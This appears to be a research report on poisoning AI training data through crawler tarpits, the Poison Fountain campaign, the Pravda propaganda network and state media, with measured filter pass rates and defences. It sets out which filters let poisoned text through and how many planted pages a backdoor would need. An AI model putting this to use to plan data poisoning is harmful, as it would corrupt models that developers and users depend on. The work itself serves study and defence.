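Some website owners use crawler traps, also called tarpits, which serve AI crawlers an endless maze of computer-generated pages. They are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth, but the pages could also end up in training data. Two of the best known, Nepenthes and Iocaine, came out in January 2025. Nepenthes generates its pages with a Markov chain, a simple model that chooses each word based on the few words before it. The text sounds normal for a phrase or two and then stops making sense.

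Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested how long such a maze can occupy a crawler. They ran one crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with pages of similar size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, it found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A developer can keep its crawler from getting stuck by limiting how many pages it takes from each site, although a strict limit would also cut off some large, useful sites.

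### The Poison Fountain campaign

Poison Fountain, which appeared around the start of 2026, aims to harm the models themselves. It generates code and text with deliberate errors for website owners to serve to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the organisers' aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and their promise of a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data. He also reports that a source told The Register the project's members work for major US AI companies. None of this measures actual harm, and Landymore cautions that AI companies might easily filter the material out.

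Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the poisoning service in August 2026, and three researchers checked 322 of them by hand. They found errors in 68% of those and none in the rest. The errors included broken logic, misused software functions and invented facts. One sports report, for example, described a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

The researchers then looked for the tools' output in the Common Crawl archive. They identified eight public sites that Reddit users said were serving it. Common Crawl stored output from three of them between January and June 2026.

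| Source | Distinct documents in Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 |
| The Nepenthes maze | 495 |
| A blogger's homemade trap | 55 |
| The other five sites | 0 |

The tools' developers ran all three sites where Common Crawl had captured junk. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in the archive. Common Crawl also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The researchers left these sites out of their main count because no Reddit post had disclosed them.

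Together these sources supplied 4,917 documents. If each were as long as an average web page, about 2,000 tokens, they would contain roughly 10 million tokens, or one in every 3 million tokens of a 30-trillion-token dataset. Making up 1% of that dataset would take 150 million such pages, about 30,000 times as many as the archive held.

The total is well above 250 documents, but the backdoor result does not apply because Poison Fountain's pages contain many unrelated errors instead of repeating one trigger. Each error competes with correct text on the same subject.

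The campaign also appears to have few active supporters. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum. Across 21 Reddit communities that support, oppose or debate AI, only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions people described involved poisoning data.

These counts could still understate the problem, because they cover only known sites and one archive. Website owners aim the tools at AI companies' crawlers, which may have collected much more junk than Common Crawl has. The companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or keep.

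### What ordinary filters let through

Developers filter web pages before training, so only some of this junk would reach a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the filters behind three public text datasets and measured how much of each kind of text would pass.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
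| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The filters removed most of the output from the crawler traps. Poison Fountain's text passed two of the three filters more often than ordinary web pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. When the filters rejected Poison Fountain's text, it was because of its format, which resembles technical documentation, rather than its errors. Most rejections came from a single formatting rule that removed an even larger share of real documentation.

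Computer code was harder to filter. The filtering process used for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. It reduced the share of faulty programs only from 66.5% to 65.2%. However, StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories, so this test shows what would happen if someone uploaded the poisoned code there.

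The researchers also searched part of FineWeb itself and found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents. They would have expected to find one, because the archive had captured 36 maze pages in the crawls they searched and their rebuilt filter let through about 3% of such pages. This match suggests that the rebuilt filters are realistic, at least for Nepenthes.

### The Pravda network

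The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to influence chatbots with propaganda. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

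A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading AI tools had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The tools identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI." They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

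An academic study in April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition. Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each chatbot every question four times in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

The two audits took place within weeks of each other, so better models are unlikely to explain most of the difference. The audits tested different chatbots with different questions. The academic researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past chatbots' safeguards. They also objected that NewsGuard had not separated claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as false. The Decoder's breakdown lists the two separately, so this objection is hard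 to judge without the original answers.

The academic study also has limits. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so they are less varied than a reader might assume. Three of those questions concerned false claims that reputable news outlets had already widely debunked, which should have made them easier for the chatbots. For a fair comparison, both teams would need to score the same chatbots' answers to the same questions.

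### Retrieval or training?

Neither audit shows that the false claims came from training. The chatbots may have retrieved them from the web while answering, and Sadeghi and Blachez themselves described the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

The academic researchers think the cause was often a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little. If someone asks about an obscure claim that only Pravda sites discuss, a search may return only those sites. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to questions that NewsGuard had written or that closely matched specific Pravda stories, and none were responses to questions about widely debunked claims.

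This explains the links better than it explains the false answers. In the study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other false answers could have come from other web pages, training data or the model's guesses, and the researchers accept that they cannot fully rule out guessing.

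A data void can also be part of a deliberate campaign. Lawfare describes how propagandists spread a story through fringe outlets until it fills the search results, and AI systems then repeat it. The campaign succeeds because reliable reporting is missing, so both explanations can be true.

One way to separate retrieval from training is to ask a model about events too recent to be in its training data. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes such a test, for which NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026. A model that finished training in the spring could not have learned about the attack from its training data. All the chatbots rejected the premise.

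Chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Traditional search results left false claims wholly unchallenged more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above those results. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its Bing summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. A company can make this kind of change without retraining a model. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal searches and that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context.

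Other reports also seem to concern retrieval. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) described chatbots that cited a banned Russian source. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (August 2026) reported that a Reddit group had once got DuckDuckGo's search summary to repeat a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Despite the headline, this is weak evidence that anyone had altered a model, because a search summary depends on the pages it retrieves.

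To test whether training on the Pravda network's articles affects models, researchers could switch off web search and put the same questions to models trained before and after the network expanded. If only the newer models repeated the network's claims, training would be a likely cause. The network is large enough to make this worth checking. If its articles average 1,000 tokens, it published 3.6 billion tokens in 2024, or about 0.012% of a 30-trillion-token dataset. That is a larger share than the 0.001% that made models repeat medical falsehoods in Alber and colleagues' experiment, though those models were much smaller and many Pravda articles are copies.

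### State media in the training data

There is better evidence that ordinary state media influences models through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies. They first looked for state-coordinated articles in open training datasets, then ran pretraining experiments and tested commercial models. They also compared languages, and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

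The comparison between languages shows only a correlation, since the countries also differ in other ways, so the researchers examined China in more detail. NPR describes one of their tests, in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English.

State media can make up much of the text available in a smaller language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb datasets. They made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data, the highest share of any language. When a model learns a language from such a narrow set of sources, its training data contains less independent reporting to balance the official version.

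Governments publish most of this material to influence people, so it is poisoning only if someone places it to change a model. Propaganda can still alter a model's answers without any hidden trigger. The resulting change in political slant is a serious problem for users, but Waight's findings do not suggest that models become worse at reasoning or programming.

### Protecting a whole dataset

Developers can reduce these risks by excluding unreliable sources. They can easily block the Pravda network's websites, which use about 150 addresses. But a blocklist misses new addresses and the outlets from which the network copies its stories. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest watching for sites that activists announce publicly, an approach that would have identified all three sites in their main count.

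Excluding bad sites does not help when an attacker adds text to a good one. Graf and colleagues ran a simulation on stored web pages to estimate how often text that strangers add to other people's pages would reach a training dataset. About 3.4% of the pages had a place for such text, 71.9% of the additions survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplied together, these figures imply that about 0.13% of the pages would carry added text into the dataset.

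At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 additions into the dataset. Even these might not be enough for a backdoor, because Graf's additions averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged more than 1,300. Filling 1% of a 30-trillion-token dataset this way would take nearly 5 trillion pages, about 20 times as many as are in Google's index. This method is therefore a plausible threat to security but not to a large model's general ability.

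The filters accepted 5.5% of the planted text and 7.2% of ordinary text from the public, so they were hardly better at stopping poison than at stopping harmless contributions. Graf and colleagues recommend removing or separately checking anything visitors have added to a page. Discarding every page with such additions would remove 3.4% of pages, which would bring a shortage of text forward by about two and a half weeks if demand doubles every year. It would also lose some useful discussion, so removing only the added text is usually better.

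Deduplication, the removal of near-identical documents, works well against campaigns that copy their material. One page from the blogger's homemade trap appeared under 13 addresses, and removing copies cut that trap's 179 captured pages to 55. Deduplication removed only 16 of the 525 pages from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, which write new text for each request or address. It might also delete thousands of copies of a Pravda network article and still keep one.

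Provenance records show where and when a developer obtained each document, which helps when the text itself gives no clue. The Nepenthes page in FineWeb had a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's record to the second, so the researchers could prove where it came from. With these records, a developer that learns of a poisoned site can find its pages and delete them before the next training run. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates, since text that strangers added between those dates deserves more suspicion. Provenance cannot reveal a problem at a site everyone trusts, and keeping several copies of each page takes storage and computation.

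Checking whether the content is correct would catch more, but it takes the most work. Because 99.7% of Poison Fountain's programs were syntactically valid, a developer would need to run code and test what it does, not just check its syntax. To check prose, the developer would need reliable sources to compare it with. Language models are a doubtful substitute for human checkers. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with the human judgements ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human checkers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

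Poisoning poses the greatest risk to smaller developers and speakers of less common languages. An attacker needs less text to dominate a subject in a language with few web pages. Developers who publish their data and filters make it easier for attackers to test poisoned text in advance, but they also let outsiders find and report it.

### What closed datasets hide

The evidence about these campaigns does not show that any of them delayed or weakened a leading model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train models on the junk they collected, so they could not measure its effect on a model's abilities. The audits of the Pravda network tested what chatbots said about the news, not how well they reasoned or wrote code.

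Because AI companies are secretive, outsiders might not hear if one found poisoned data, spent weeks removing it or restarted a training run. Developers might also miss a small loss of ability themselves, because they rarely train a second model of the same size on clean data for comparison.

This uncertainty matters more for security than for ability. Good test scores are fair evidence that poisoning has not greatly reduced a model's general ability, but they provide almost no evidence about whether someone has planted a backdoor.

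Developers could reduce the uncertainty without publishing their datasets. They could search them for pages from Poison Fountain, known crawler traps and the Pravda network, then report how many they found before and after filtering. They could also train two small models, one with those pages and one without, and compare the models' abilities and their answers on the subjects the campaigns target.
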